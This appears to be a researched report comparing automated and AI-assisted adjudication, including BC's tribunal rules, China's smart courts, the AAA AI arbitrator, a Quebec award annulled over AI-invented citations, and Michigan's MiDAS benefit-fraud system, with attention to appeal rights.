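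Few people use judicial review. In 2024/25 there were 33 applications, 18 of them about small claims. Members issued 1,081 final decisions on small claims that year, or about 60 for every application. The annual report does not give a success rate. It summarises four selected court cases, and the tribunal's decision stood in two of them, but that sample cannot show how most applications end. The report also does not include the number of objections filed before 2022, so readers cannot tell from it how many losing parties used the old route, how often the Provincial Court reached a different result, or how many errors the fresh hearing corrected.

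In 2024/25 the tribunal ruled on 83 requests to cancel a default decision or a decision against a party who had broken the rules, and granted 73 of them. That is few compared with the 1,097 such decisions that members made that year. The tribunal granted 43% of requests between April 2019 and March 2022, and 83% in the following three years. It usually grants a request because the respondent never received notice of the claim, which can happen because its rules for delivering documents are more flexible than the courts'.

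The loss of the fresh hearing would matter more if software replaced the human members who now consider both sides at first instance. Even now, the sums at stake can be much larger than $400. Since March 2026 the tribunal has been able to award up to $75,000 in damages over an intimate image, and judicial review is the only way to challenge its decisions in court.

### The tribunal's rules on AI

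Since February 2026, the Civil Resolution Tribunal has barred parties from citing cases or legislation that do not exist and from submitting fake evidence, including evidence that an AI tool created or altered. Its guidance, *Can I use AI tools in evidence and arguments?*, advises people not to rely on tools such as ChatGPT for legal information or reasoning, but does not ban them outright. If false material from an AI tool wastes time, a tribunal member can order the person who submitted it to compensate the other side for their legal expenses and time.

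The province's ordinary courts are experimenting with AI for paperwork. The Action Committee's *Repository of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiatives in Canadian Courts and Tribunals*, current to February 2026, describes a tool that reads responses to civil claims and files them automatically if the text is accurate enough. The courts expect to need the tool's reading function less as more people fill in forms by answering plain questions online, much as Solution Explorer users do. A well-designed question tree can therefore replace some uses of AI.

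The tribunal does not appear to have published a policy on whether its members may use AI, though some federal tribunals have. The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal's *Practice Direction* states that members do not use AI to write decisions or analyse evidence, and the Canada Agricultural Review Tribunal's *Practice Note re* artificial intelligence states that parties are entitled to a decision made by a human. British Columbia's tribunal has a large backlog and decides most cases from written documents, so its members may be tempted to let AI draft their rulings. If they did, a clear policy on disclosure would matter to Jonas, because he would have only 60 days to find a serious error.

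## China's smart courts

Since 2024, judges in Shenzhen have used AI to draft the reasons for their rulings. The system is part of a national programme usually called "smart courts", which also includes online courts, sentencing tools and software that compares a judge's draft with earlier rulings. Officially, a human judge decides every case. It is less clear how free the judge is to disagree with the software, and this matters most in small claims, where the first judgment is final.

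### Internet courts and "AI judges"

China opened an internet court in Hangzhou in 2017 and two more in Beijing and Guangzhou in 2018, originally for disputes that arise online, such as disputes over internet purchases and copyright. Parties file claims, upload evidence and attend hearings online. Software handles the files and the video link, while a human judge hears both sides and decides. The loser can normally appeal to an ordinary higher court.

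Hangzhou is also the city whose "AI judge" Harvard International Review compared to the Estonian one. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems*, a district court there introduced a similarly named "AI assistant judge", developed by the technology company Alibaba, in September 2019. It helped human judges during hearings and did not replace them.

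Other reports are easy to misread in the same way. The South China Morning Post described court AI as involved in every aspect of China's legal system, but AI can be involved in a case without deciding it. Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (September 2026) describes rules for how courts should decide disputes about AI, such as those over deepfakes and accidents involving self-driving cars, rather than rules for using AI to decide cases.

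### The 2022 opinion

The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, also sets policy for lower courts. In December 2022 it issued an opinion on AI, *最高人民法院关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022). Under the opinion, AI may not replace a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Its output is for reference only, and the judge remains responsible for the ruling. Users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

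Within these limits, the opinion encourages courts to use AI widely, including to review evidence, find relevant laws and similar cases, draft and check documents, and separate simple cases from complex ones. Developers must let the responsible authorities inspect their systems. But the opinion does not require judges to tell the parties when they have used AI, so a losing party may not know there was any use of AI to challenge.

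The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated the main principle to the national legislature in March 2026. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), Zhang said that AI must keep an assistive role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

### How Shenzhen's judges use AI drafts

Shenzhen's courts began using their AI system in June 2024. Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an interview with Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, describes how it works. The city's intermediate court built it with a technology company and assigned 11 judges to the project full-time. They further trained an existing Chinese language model on laws, published judgments, legal scholarship and answers to judges' questions. The system at first handled only civil and commercial cases, but it now covers criminal and administrative cases too.

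If Marta and Jonas lived in Shenzhen, the system would read her claim, his reply and their evidence, then summarise the facts and list the points in dispute, such as whether two of the chairs wobble. It would also suggest questions for the judge to ask at the hearing, a feature the court considers most useful for inexperienced judges.

The judge then reaches a provisional decision, and the model drafts reasons to support it. The judge revises the draft and issues the judgment. Although the ruling is AI-drafted, the judge chooses the result before the model drafts reasons for it, which avoids much of the danger Dymitruk saw in software that suggests a result before the judge has formed a view.

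It does not avoid all of it, because the summary comes before the provisional decision. If the summary leaves out Jonas's photographs, the judge may decide against him without looking at them. In *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线* (2026), Chen and Xu, who study law at Nankai University, point out that summarising evidence and ranking similar cases can look like clerical work but affect how a judge understands a case.

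Liu and his colleagues raise a different concern, which they call an "echo" of bias. A judge who has to write out the reasons for a ruling sometimes discovers that they are unsound. A model that supplies a well-organised argument for whatever the judge has provisionally decided may remove this check and reinforce the judge's mistake. Liu admits that there is not yet enough evidence for this effect. If he is right, the losing party would also find it harder to challenge a wrong ruling on appeal, because the reasons would be more polished.

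Liu expects judges to keep making the first decision for at least another ten years. One of his reasons is that AI cannot yet judge facts from complex evidence, but AI is improving so quickly that this may change much sooner. His other reason is that Chinese judges are responsible for the quality of their cases for life, which gives them a strong motive to keep control of the result.

He is less worried about invented law. The system looks up statutes in an official database before it writes, and Chinese judgments do not rely on earlier cases in their reasoning, so the model has fewer sources to get wrong. Judges who used it told him that false citations were rare. But Sprick (2026), in *AI for China's Courts*, reports that language models tested on LawBench, a Chinese set of legal tasks, were good at predicting criminal sentences but much worse at citing and applying specific articles of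 law. Looking up the text should help the model cite the right article, but the model could still misapply it.

### What the official numbers show

By June 2026 Shenzhen's judges had used the system in more than 600,000 cases. According to the court's own figures, reported by Zheng (2026) in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the provincial average.

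These figures do not show how much of the increase was due to AI. The court might also have received simpler cases, settled more cases or put more pressure on its judges. The figures also do not show how often the rulings were wrong. A judge with 744 cases a year has to finish about three every working day, which leaves little time to compare an AI draft with the evidence. If AI saves time and the court fills it with more cases, human review may be no more thorough than before.

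Claims about the wider programme are harder still to assess. Court officials said that AI had cut judges' average workload by more than a third and saved citizens 1.7 billion working hours between 2019 and 2021, according to the South China Morning Post. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported that a judge hearing a dispute with a property management company had generated more than 70% of a draft judgment with one click. The judge found its reasoning "highly satisfactory" but said that the language needed work. The 70% figure does not measure how much of the decision was automated, because a judge could leave 90% of the text to software and still write the most important paragraph.

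Liu's research is more independent, though small. He spoke to about 20 judges and developers between July and November 2024 and has stayed in touch with them. Many judges resisted the system at first, but most of those who tried it came to use it often. A senior judge in company cases valued it for retaining details from a long file. Others found it of little use in very simple or very complex cases.

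### Drafting in other courts

A court in Suzhou, in Jiangsu province, tried AI drafting before Shenzhen's court did. Its 2023 test covered disputes over loans, employment and housing leases, according to Asia Business Daily's *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings*.

Judges in Shenzhen have to decide before seeing a draft, but judges elsewhere may have less control over the draft. In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026), Luo, who did fieldwork in Chinese courts, describes experimental systems that draft the whole judgment from templates, including the result. Judges at one court in Jiangsu called this "multiple-choice justice" because they had so little room to add their own views.

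The Supreme People's Court introduced its own language model, Faxin, in November 2024. Courts can build other tools on this general legal model, whose training data include almost 160 million court decisions. The public can also use it for legal advice, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils AI model to facilitate judicial work* (2024). Sprick notes that the model's publisher advertises its "correct political orientation", so it may favour official policy where the law leaves a judge some choice. He found no published results for it on LawBench.

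AI drafting is now spreading through the courts' national case-handling platform. In September 2026, 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026) reported that 23 courts in 11 provinces were trying out functions from Shenzhen's system, with more to follow. Sprick cites a much higher figure from a 2023 report on court technology, which said that 98% of Chinese courts used generative AI. Given its date, that figure probably includes simpler programs that fill in standard documents. It also counts the courts that have a tool, not the rulings written with it.

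### Sentencing recommendations

Shanghai's "206" system compares a criminal case with past ones and recommends a sentence. It takes more than 50 factors into account, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. A prosecutor uses the result to propose a sentence, and the judge must decide whether to accept it.

Wu and Lin (2026) studied the system in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, using fieldwork and data from Shanghai's prosecution service. Cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it.

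The study provides better evidence than a court's announcement, but a higher acceptance rate does not prove that the sentences were fairer. The software learned from past judgments, so judges would be expected to agree with it. Judges may also have checked less carefully, and prosecutors may have used the software more in straightforward cases. Wu and Lin found that prosecutors who saw the recommended sentence first found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts justified a different one.

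Defence lawyers cannot use the system and often do not know that the prosecution has. Prosecutors can show a suspect the prediction while negotiating a guilty plea. A suspect who accepts the deal may never learn what the software left out, so a later appeal is unlikely to correct the omission. In Shanghai the software influences a case well before it reaches a judge, whereas Vos's warning, in a passage on Chinese sentencing, was about judges with 1,000 decisions to approve.

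Wu and Lin suggest, as safeguards, that judges should form their own opinion before they see the recommendation and that the defence should have access to the same tools.

### Warnings before the ruling

The software in Chinese courts most likely to affect appeals finds similar cases and alerts judges when their draft rulings depart from them. Earlier rulings are not formally a source of law in China, although courts must refer to the "guiding cases" that the Supreme People's Court selects.

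According to Luo, judges must search for similar cases before ruling, and internal court authorities often define what counts as similar. If a draft ruling differs too much from those cases or from the court's guidelines, the system flags it, and some systems propose a correction. The judge must justify the difference to the court's leadership before going ahead. An official at one provincial high court described the change as a move from people watching people to algorithms watching people.

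Suppose Jonas's judge thinks that two wobbly chairs justify taking €100 off the bill, but courts in similar cases have usually awarded the full price. The judge could still make the reduction after an alert, but would have to defend it to a superior. With hundreds of other cases waiting, it is easier to award the full €400. Jonas could not tell from the judgment that the alert had changed the outcome.

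Judges have another reason to conform. *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (2025) reports that when a higher court changes or overturns a ruling, it counts against the judge who made it. A judge who expects the appeal court to follow the same earlier cases therefore takes a risk by departing from them. Luo argues that this makes appeals less meaningful, because the first ruling already has the algorithm's authority behind it. The appeal judges may also use the same database and receive similar alerts, in which case Jonas would be asking a second person to resist the same pressure.

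This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 opinion, under which AI output is only for reference and users can decline it. But the opinion also supports using AI in court management to warn about unusual rulings, so a judge may be free to ignore the software but still have to answer to a superior who takes it into account.

A good argument for the warnings is that two people with the same claim over broken chairs should not get different results because they live in different districts. The Supreme People's Court's *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026) describes consultation meetings in autumn 2026 at which one participant said that AI with access to the courts' case database would give people in different regions rulings of the same high quality. A warning can also catch an obvious mistake before the loser has to pay for an appeal, and it may discourage a judge from favouring a friend.

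The argument is strongest when the difference between two rulings is arbitrary and weakest when the facts differ or the earlier rulings were wrong. A program that measures distance from past cases cannot reliably distinguish these situations. Luo's evidence consists of documents and judges' descriptions, not counts, so it does not show how often a warning changes a ruling or whether the changes are mostly improvements.

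### Small claims without an appeal

In most Chinese civil cases the loser can appeal once. But under the small claims procedure in Article 165 of the Civil Procedure Law, as amended in 2023, the first judgment is final in simple disputes over sums of up to half the province's average annual wage for the previous year. That limit is tens of thousands of yuan or more, so Jonas's €400, about 3,000 yuan, is well below it. For claims above the limit but no more than twice the average wage, the parties can agree to use the procedure and give up their appeal.

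The law excludes some cases from the procedure, including those with a foreign element, those in which one party has disappeared and those that need an expert assessment. If the court needed an expert to examine the chairs, Jonas would keep his right to appeal. He would also keep it if he made a counterclaim against Marta, for instance because a chair had collapsed and damaged his floor.

Jonas can also object before the hearing that his case does not belong in the small claims procedure. This objection is much weaker than a German debtor's, because he has to persuade the court, and if he succeeds, the case only moves to another procedure and no ruling is cancelled.

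After the judgment, he can only ask for a retrial, normally within six months. He needs one of the grounds in the law, such as new evidence strong enough to overturn the result, forged evidence or a mistake of law. He applies to the court that ruled against him, and Marta can usually collect the money while it considers his request. If the court grants a retrial, a panel of judges rehears the case. He cannot appeal the panel's decision either, unless the retrial was granted because the small claims procedure should not have applied.

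For a small claim, the human judge at first instance is the main safeguard, and often the only one. If that judge signed an AI draft without checking it, Jonas would be in nearly the same position as if a machine had decided the case with no right of appeal.

It is unclear how often courts use AI drafts in these cases. Shenzhen's district courts, which hear small claims, have the system, and Suzhou's trial covered kinds of dispute that often involve small sums. But Liu found that Shenzhen judges who specialise in small loans had little interest in the software, because their cases rarely need complicated reasoning. Chinese courts can also issue small claims judgments in a short form that states little more than the parties, the claim and the result, so there may be hardly any reasoning to draft. The short form saves time without AI, but it also gives Jonas less reasoning to challenge if he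 wants a retrial.

### The rules now in preparation

The Supreme People's Court is preparing a more detailed opinion on AI in judging. According to its November account of the consultation, participants agreed that judges must lead, that quality matters more than speed and that courts should not rush to adopt AI to be first. One official wanted a separate chapter on prohibited uses. Others proposed ethical tests before courts use a system and more consultation with front-line judges.

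Chen and Xu would go further, arguing that judges must keep control of decisions rather than just sign a machine's conclusions, and that people need a way to find out about and challenge any AI output that affects their case. Having such a way would help Jonas more than another statement that judges are responsible, particularly in a small claim, where he might use what he learned to ask for a retrial.

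To check how AI affects rulings, outsiders also need access to them. Chinese courts published 19.2 million judgments online in 2020, about 5 million in 2023 and almost 11 million in 2025. Liu wants the courts to publish all their judgments.

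## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private arbitrations in the United States, offers AI drafting only when both sides agree, whereas Chinese courts adopted it without asking the parties. Its "AI arbitrator", launched on 3 November 2025, assesses the evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator edits and signs. Courts can rarely overturn the award, so the loser depends heavily on how carefully the human arbitrator checked the draft.

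### From the claim to the award

Suppose Marta now runs a joinery firm in Ohio and has fitted cupboards in a house that Jonas, a builder, is renovating. He refuses to pay her $20,000 bill because some of the doors do not close. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure.

Marta files her claim online and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fee and the human arbitrator's pay. Jonas has 10 business days to agree to the process. Unlike at the Dutch e-Court, his silence does not count as agreement. If he refuses, Marta gets her money back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if their contract provides for it. If he agrees, both consent to the software making a "preliminary decision" that a human arbitrator will review and finalise.

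Each side then uploads its arguments and evidence, and Marta can reply to Jonas. No witnesses appear. The software summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal sources, and each side checks the summary of its own case. Both can also comment on an overall summary of the dispute. If the software has wrongly described Jonas's complaint as being about the colour of the doors, he can correct it at this stage.

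The software also selects the human arbitrator from the association's list. If either side objects, for instance because of bias, the association removes the arbitrator and the software picks a replacement. It is odd for a program to choose the person who will check its work, although the association decides who is on the list.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* web page describes the remaining steps. The software summarises the key issues, and the arbitrator edits the summary. The software then analyses the issues, and the arbitrator can comment on the analysis. Finally, the software drafts the award, and the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

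Involving the arbitrator at several stages is better than asking for one signature at the end, because the arbitrator can notice a missing issue before the software drafts an award that omits it. But the rules let the arbitrator read the software's analysis before reaching a view, whereas Shenzhen's judges choose the result before their model drafts any reasons.

The parties can review the case summary, but not the analysis or the draft award. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article from an American law firm, suggests that access to the summary may make the process more transparent than the association's ordinary arbitrations. This is a fair point about the summary, but if Jonas loses, he will not learn whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or approved it unchanged.

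### Training, price and savings

The association developed the software with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consulting firm McKinsey. They trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that if past arbitrators consistently favoured certain clauses or industry practices, the software may do the same. Arbitration awards are often confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check for this bias. A human arbitrator from the same industry may also miss it, because the result would look normal.

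Sources conflict on how large a claim can be. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (May 2026) gives a limit of $25,000, but the association's rules state no limit and cover all two-party disputes on its platform. For a $25,000 claim, the filing fee is a tenth of the amount claimed. In the dispute over the €400 chairs, the fee would be several times Marta's bill, so the service is no use for disputes that small.

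The association estimates that the service costs 35–45% less and takes 20–25% less time than its ordinary documents-only arbitrations. Its website attributes similar figures to "early results", but they did not come from real cases. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* had already given them in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to "early testing".

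Akin Gump reports that the association has also projected that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That would save 40–50% of the time, about twice the other estimate. Either saving depends on the parties, because the software can speed up the arbitrator's work but cannot make Jonas file his photographs early. If Marta, Jonas and the arbitrator all use the full time the rules give them, the case lasts nine weeks, plus the time for commenting on the summaries.

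### Few cases and a simulator

In early 2026 the service had one case on its docket. By March it had not issued an award, which Quinn Emanuel attribute partly to the need for both sides to agree. Once a dispute has started, they may not both want a quick ruling. Jonas keeps the $20,000 while the case runs, so he may prefer a slower procedure. The parties can also agree in advance in their contract, but according to the National Law Review, an existing clause that only names the association's rules does not commit them to the AI arbitrator.

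The association has since extended the service to commercial cases, still limited to those with two parties and no witnesses. The service's web page lists five prizes and a nomination, but not the number of arbitral awards issued. In May, the association planned to add disputes between health insurers and the providers who bill them next. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, had promoted the service as the association's chief executive. She was due to step down on 2 October, according to Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*.

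The association has also built a Resolution Simulator, which it announced in March 2026. One party submits its side of a dispute and receives a non-binding simulated decision. The law firm Dechert expected the simulator to be available in June for commercial and construction disputes. *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, which the association published that month, describes it as a tool for planning a case and preparing to settle.

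The simulator might persuade some sceptical lawyers to try the real service, and it could show Marta that her claim is weaker than she thought. But it uses only the material she gives it, so if she leaves out Jonas's photographs of the doors, the result may overstate her chances. It also uses the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator, so she could revise her arguments until she won in the simulator and then file them in the real case. Jonas could do the same, but a large company with many disputes would get more practice than either of them.

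### Why the human comes before the award

A court could let a machine rule first and a human judge correct it on appeal, but this would not work well in American arbitration because an arbitrator's award is almost final. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, explains in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that the Federal Arbitration Act lets courts overturn an award only if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, engaged in misconduct or showed bias. Courts generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning.

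An ordinary legal mistake is not one of these grounds. Suppose the contract lets Jonas withhold payment until Marta has fixed the doors, but the software misreads the clause and the arbitrator does not notice. Jonas would still have to pay. A contract clause allowing a broader court appeal would not have helped, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008) that parties cannot add to the grounds in the act.

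The association's own rules offer little more. Within 10 business days of the award, either side can ask the arbitrator to correct clerical, typographical or calculation errors. If the draft added up Marta's invoices wrongly, the arbitrator can fix the total, but may not reconsider whether Jonas owes the money.

Marta and Jonas can reduce the risk by agreeing at the start that the award will be only advisory. The loser can then reject it and take the dispute elsewhere, where neither side can use the award as evidence. This is closer to a first ruling followed by a full human hearing, but it lacks the finality that attracts many businesses to arbitration. A loser who rejects the award has also paid for a procedure that did not resolve the dispute.

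### Whether signing a draft is deciding

The association has described the software's role in different ways. Before the launch, LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) reported that the software would evaluate the merits of cases and generate recommendations. Under the rules it makes a preliminary decision, but the association says on its website that it "does not make case decisions on its own". These descriptions are compatible if the human arbitrator reconsiders the result, but if the arbitrator only reads and signs the draft, the preliminary decision is in practice final.

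A Quebec court considered a related problem in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, decided on 22 April 2026. A human arbitrator had dismissed a C$1,225,000 claim against a public health authority because it came too late. Every legal source cited in the award was fictitious. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, said that he had written the award himself and then asked an AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. The court concluded that he had improperly delegated his power to decide, and annulled the award.

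Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) summarises the court's test as allowing AI to assist the decision but not drive it. The court compared AI to a law clerk, who can help while the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasoning. It added that minor use of AI, or a few wrong references, would not necessarily invalidate an award. Sookman's *AI ethics court overturns arbitration decision* (2026) traces the ruling to the principle that whoever decides a case must have heard it. Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's decision.

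Jeanniot says he reached his conclusion before he used AI, which would mean he did more of the deciding than the association's rules require. The main difference is consent, since Marta and Jonas would know from the start that software was drafting the award, whereas the parties in Quebec had to work it out from citations they could not trace. Mayer Brown regard the association's safeguards, including consent and mandatory human review, as a useful model.

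But Marta and Jonas would be consenting to a draft that a human reviews, and they would struggle to prove that the review was careless. Invented citations exposed the problem with the Quebec award, but a draft that drew the wrong conclusion from real cases would leave no such trace. The association's rules also bar the parties from calling the arbitrator or the association's employees to testify in court, so Jonas could not question the arbitrator under oath about how long he or she had spent on the case.

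Gorer worries that arbitrators could gradually become reviewers of machine output and stop judging cases independently. The association makes the arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting the software's mistakes, but under its rules the losing party cannot hold the arbitrator liable for missing one. A later section covers studies of how well human reviewers catch errors.

American courts have not settled how much an arbitrator may delegate. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant accused one of the association's arbitrators of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute in 2024, before the AI arbitrator existed. A federal court in California dismissed the challenge for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025 and did not rule on the use of AI. Horton doubts that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award in the United States.

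An award could be more open to challenge abroad. French law requires an arbitrator to be a natural person, and a French court could annul an award if a party showed that software had decided the case and the arbitrator had only signed the award. Akin Gump warns that a losing party might also resist enforcement under the New York Convention, the main treaty on foreign awards, by arguing that arbitrators did not make the award or that it violates public policy. A human signature weakens these arguments but does not rule them out.

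### California's bill

On 29 January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI. Bloomberg Government reported in February that California could become the first state with such a ban. The bill then went to the Assembly, where a vote was possible before August.

The bill might not stop the association's service, since the association says that the human arbitrator decides. An opponent could dispute this by pointing to the words "preliminary decision" in the association's rules. A court would then have to determine how much an arbitrator must do before a decision counts as the arbitrator's own, and it is hard to tell from a signed award whether the arbitrator did enough.

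A state ban on AI in arbitration might also conflict with federal law, because the Supreme Court does not allow states to interfere with the fundamental features of arbitration under the Federal Arbitration Act. Horton thinks a complete ban would be vulnerable for this reason, unless the Court held that the act itself rules out automation. He could imagine a state banning only fully automated arbitration, or allowing it on conditions such as transparency.

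### Arbitrus and arbitration without a human

Arbitrus, another American system, would decide private arbitrations without a human arbitrator. Its makers argue that arbitration is legitimate because the parties agreed to it, so courts should enforce an agreement to let a machine decide as they would any other contract. They also argue that software is cheaper and more predictable than a human. If it interprets the same clause the same way every time, adding a human reviewer brings back some of the cost and inconsistency that the parties wanted to avoid.

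Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the Federal Arbitration Act basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements and awards according to their terms. But the act dates from 1925, when nobody was thinking about robot arbitrators, and she questions whether courts would enforce an award that no human had signed off on.

The case for Arbitrus is strongest when two companies with lawyers have negotiated the contract. They can test the software, compare its price with a human arbitrator's and decide which mistakes they are willing to risk. A customer who accepts a phone company's standard terms has done none of this. The company wrote the arbitration clause and chose the provider, and the customer may first hear of the software when a dispute begins. A provider that depends on companies for its cases also has a reason to keep them satisfied.

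Predictability can hurt consumers too. If the software misreads a cancellation clause, it will do so for every customer, and courts could not correct the error as an ordinary mistake of law. Human arbitrators would probably disagree with one another about the clause, which might alert someone to the problem.

The association may face the same objection if it extends its own service to consumer and employment disputes, as it plans to. Both sides have to opt in, but this protects customers and employees much less if a company can put their agreement into a standard contract.

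## Automated benefit decisions in Michigan and Australia

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan found tens of thousands of unemployed people guilty of fraud using a computer system called MiDAS. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia claimed money back from hundreds of thousands of people under an automated scheme known as Robodebt. Unlike the American Arbitration Association, neither government asked people for their consent before software decided their cases.

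These decisions were made by government agencies rather than courts, but they closely resembled the robot judge in the Estonian story because software made the findings and humans heard the appeals. Officials and judges later reviewed what happened, so there is evidence of what the appeals achieved. Neither system needed AI, and the most damaging step in both was a simple arithmetic division.

### How MiDAS found fraud

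Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had some reason to want a stricter system. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), state auditors had found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years. The state asked bidders for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. One of its contractors recommended automation partly because staff thought it too harsh to find people guilty of fraud and were reluctant to do so.

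The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* gives the fullest account of how MiDAS worked. Employers report wages by quarter. If an employer did not break the total down by week, MiDAS divided it by 13 and assumed that the person had earned that amount each week. Someone who worked in April, lost the job and claimed benefits in June would therefore appear to have earned wages while receiving benefits.

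The software then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers, and three of them led to a finding of fraud even if the person had denied intending to deceive. One was "I needed the money", and the other two were that somebody else had filed the claim or reported to the agency for them. Anyone who did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, was guilty by default. Fraud requires intent under Michigan law, but MiDAS could not determine whether a person had meant to mislead.

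### Missed notices and fourfold penalties

People who had chosen to go paperless received a generic email that told them to check their online account but did not mention fraud. MiDAS checked claims from the previous six years, so many of the people contacted had found work long before and had no reason to log in. The agency also kept mailing letters to addresses after earlier letters sent there had been returned.

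After a finding of fraud, MiDAS sent two notices with the same title and form number, often under different case numbers. Neither mentioned the other or explained why the agency thought the person had lied on purpose. A person who had been overpaid by less than $500 normally had to repay the money plus a penalty of twice that amount. The penalty was four times the amount for overpayments of $500 or more. Interest was 1% a month.

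The person had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge, an official who hears challenges to agencies' decisions. The notices did not mention that a person with a good reason could appeal late. After the 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment, and the agency could then take tax refunds and part of the person's wages.

Khadija Cole's notice listed earnings of exactly $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency claimed back $4,706 and added a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so hers is not a clear case of a false accusation. But identical earnings for 13 weeks should have made someone at the agency doubt the figures.

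A timely appeal did not always stop the agency from collecting. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court describes how Grant Bauserman learned in December 2014 that the agency claimed he owed $19,910. He appealed in time, and the hearings office sent the matter back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. That September, the agency finally read what he had submitted and accepted that he had been entitled to every payment. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, missed his notice because it went to an online account he no longer used. The agency also took his tax refunds and rejected his appeal as late, but it later reconsidered and returned the money.

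### How many people appealed

In 2017 the state finished a review of the fraud findings from this period. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results, which cover 49,910 people, some with more than one case:

| Type of case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved through an appeal | 4,955 | Not reviewed |
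| No appeal, originally decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| No appeal, passed by the computer to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

People had appealed in only about 7% of cases. In the rest, the state reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. Even if every appealed finding had been wrong, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the errors.

Those who did appeal had good prospects. A state audit reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed. They reversed, dismissed or modified the others, or sent them back to the agency. A case sent back was not a win for the claimant, as Bauserman discovered. Appellants also had to wait in a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 appeals in April 2015.

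In most of the reversed cases, the person had received too much money but had not meant to cheat, so the agency was right about the overpayment and wrong about the fraud. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to reply, so the 85% reversal rate partly reflects a decision that not replying does not prove fraud, rather than a fresh look at each person's conduct. That decision was surely correct, but it means that some of the people cleared may have been dishonest.

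Many accounts of MiDAS give a higher error rate of 93%, which comes from an early review of only some of the cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported those early findings before the full results were available.

### How much MiDAS decided alone

The state once estimated that MiDAS had potentially decided only 14.8% of the cases by itself. Yet in its own review, the state classed 40,195 cases, almost 60% of the total, as originally resolved by computer. The figures probably differ because of what was counted as a human decision. An employee might record that no questionnaire had come back, and the software would then issue a finding of fraud overnight. In other cases an employee made the finding by following the same decision tree as the software.

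The plaintiffs in federal court first alleged that humans had reviewed hardly any of the cases, but later dropped this claim and argued that the review was cursory. The documents better support this weaker claim. It is also more worrying for anyone who wants a human to sign a machine's rulings, because 44% of the findings that had gone to an investigator were also wrong.

The investigators often started from bad data. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported on 14,454 cases in which staff had played some part. The agency had overturned almost half of them, and in 72% of these reversals it had averaged the person's quarterly wages. An employee who took the average for the person's actual weekly earnings would naturally have concluded that the person was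 hiding wages.

### How the lawsuits ended

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, four months after a group of claimants sued. Its director said she did so because staff had told her that the system was finding fraud too often. In November the US Department of Labor concluded that the practice had broken federal law. The agency settled the claimants' lawsuit in February 2017, agreeing to review its automated findings, and refunded more than $20.8 million.

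Bauserman and Broe wanted damages as well as their money back. The state argued that unemployment law already gave them other remedies. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court disagreed 4–3, ruling that those procedures could not make up for the state taking people's property without a fair process. Chief Justice Bridget McCormack, who later led the American Arbitration Association, was in the majority.

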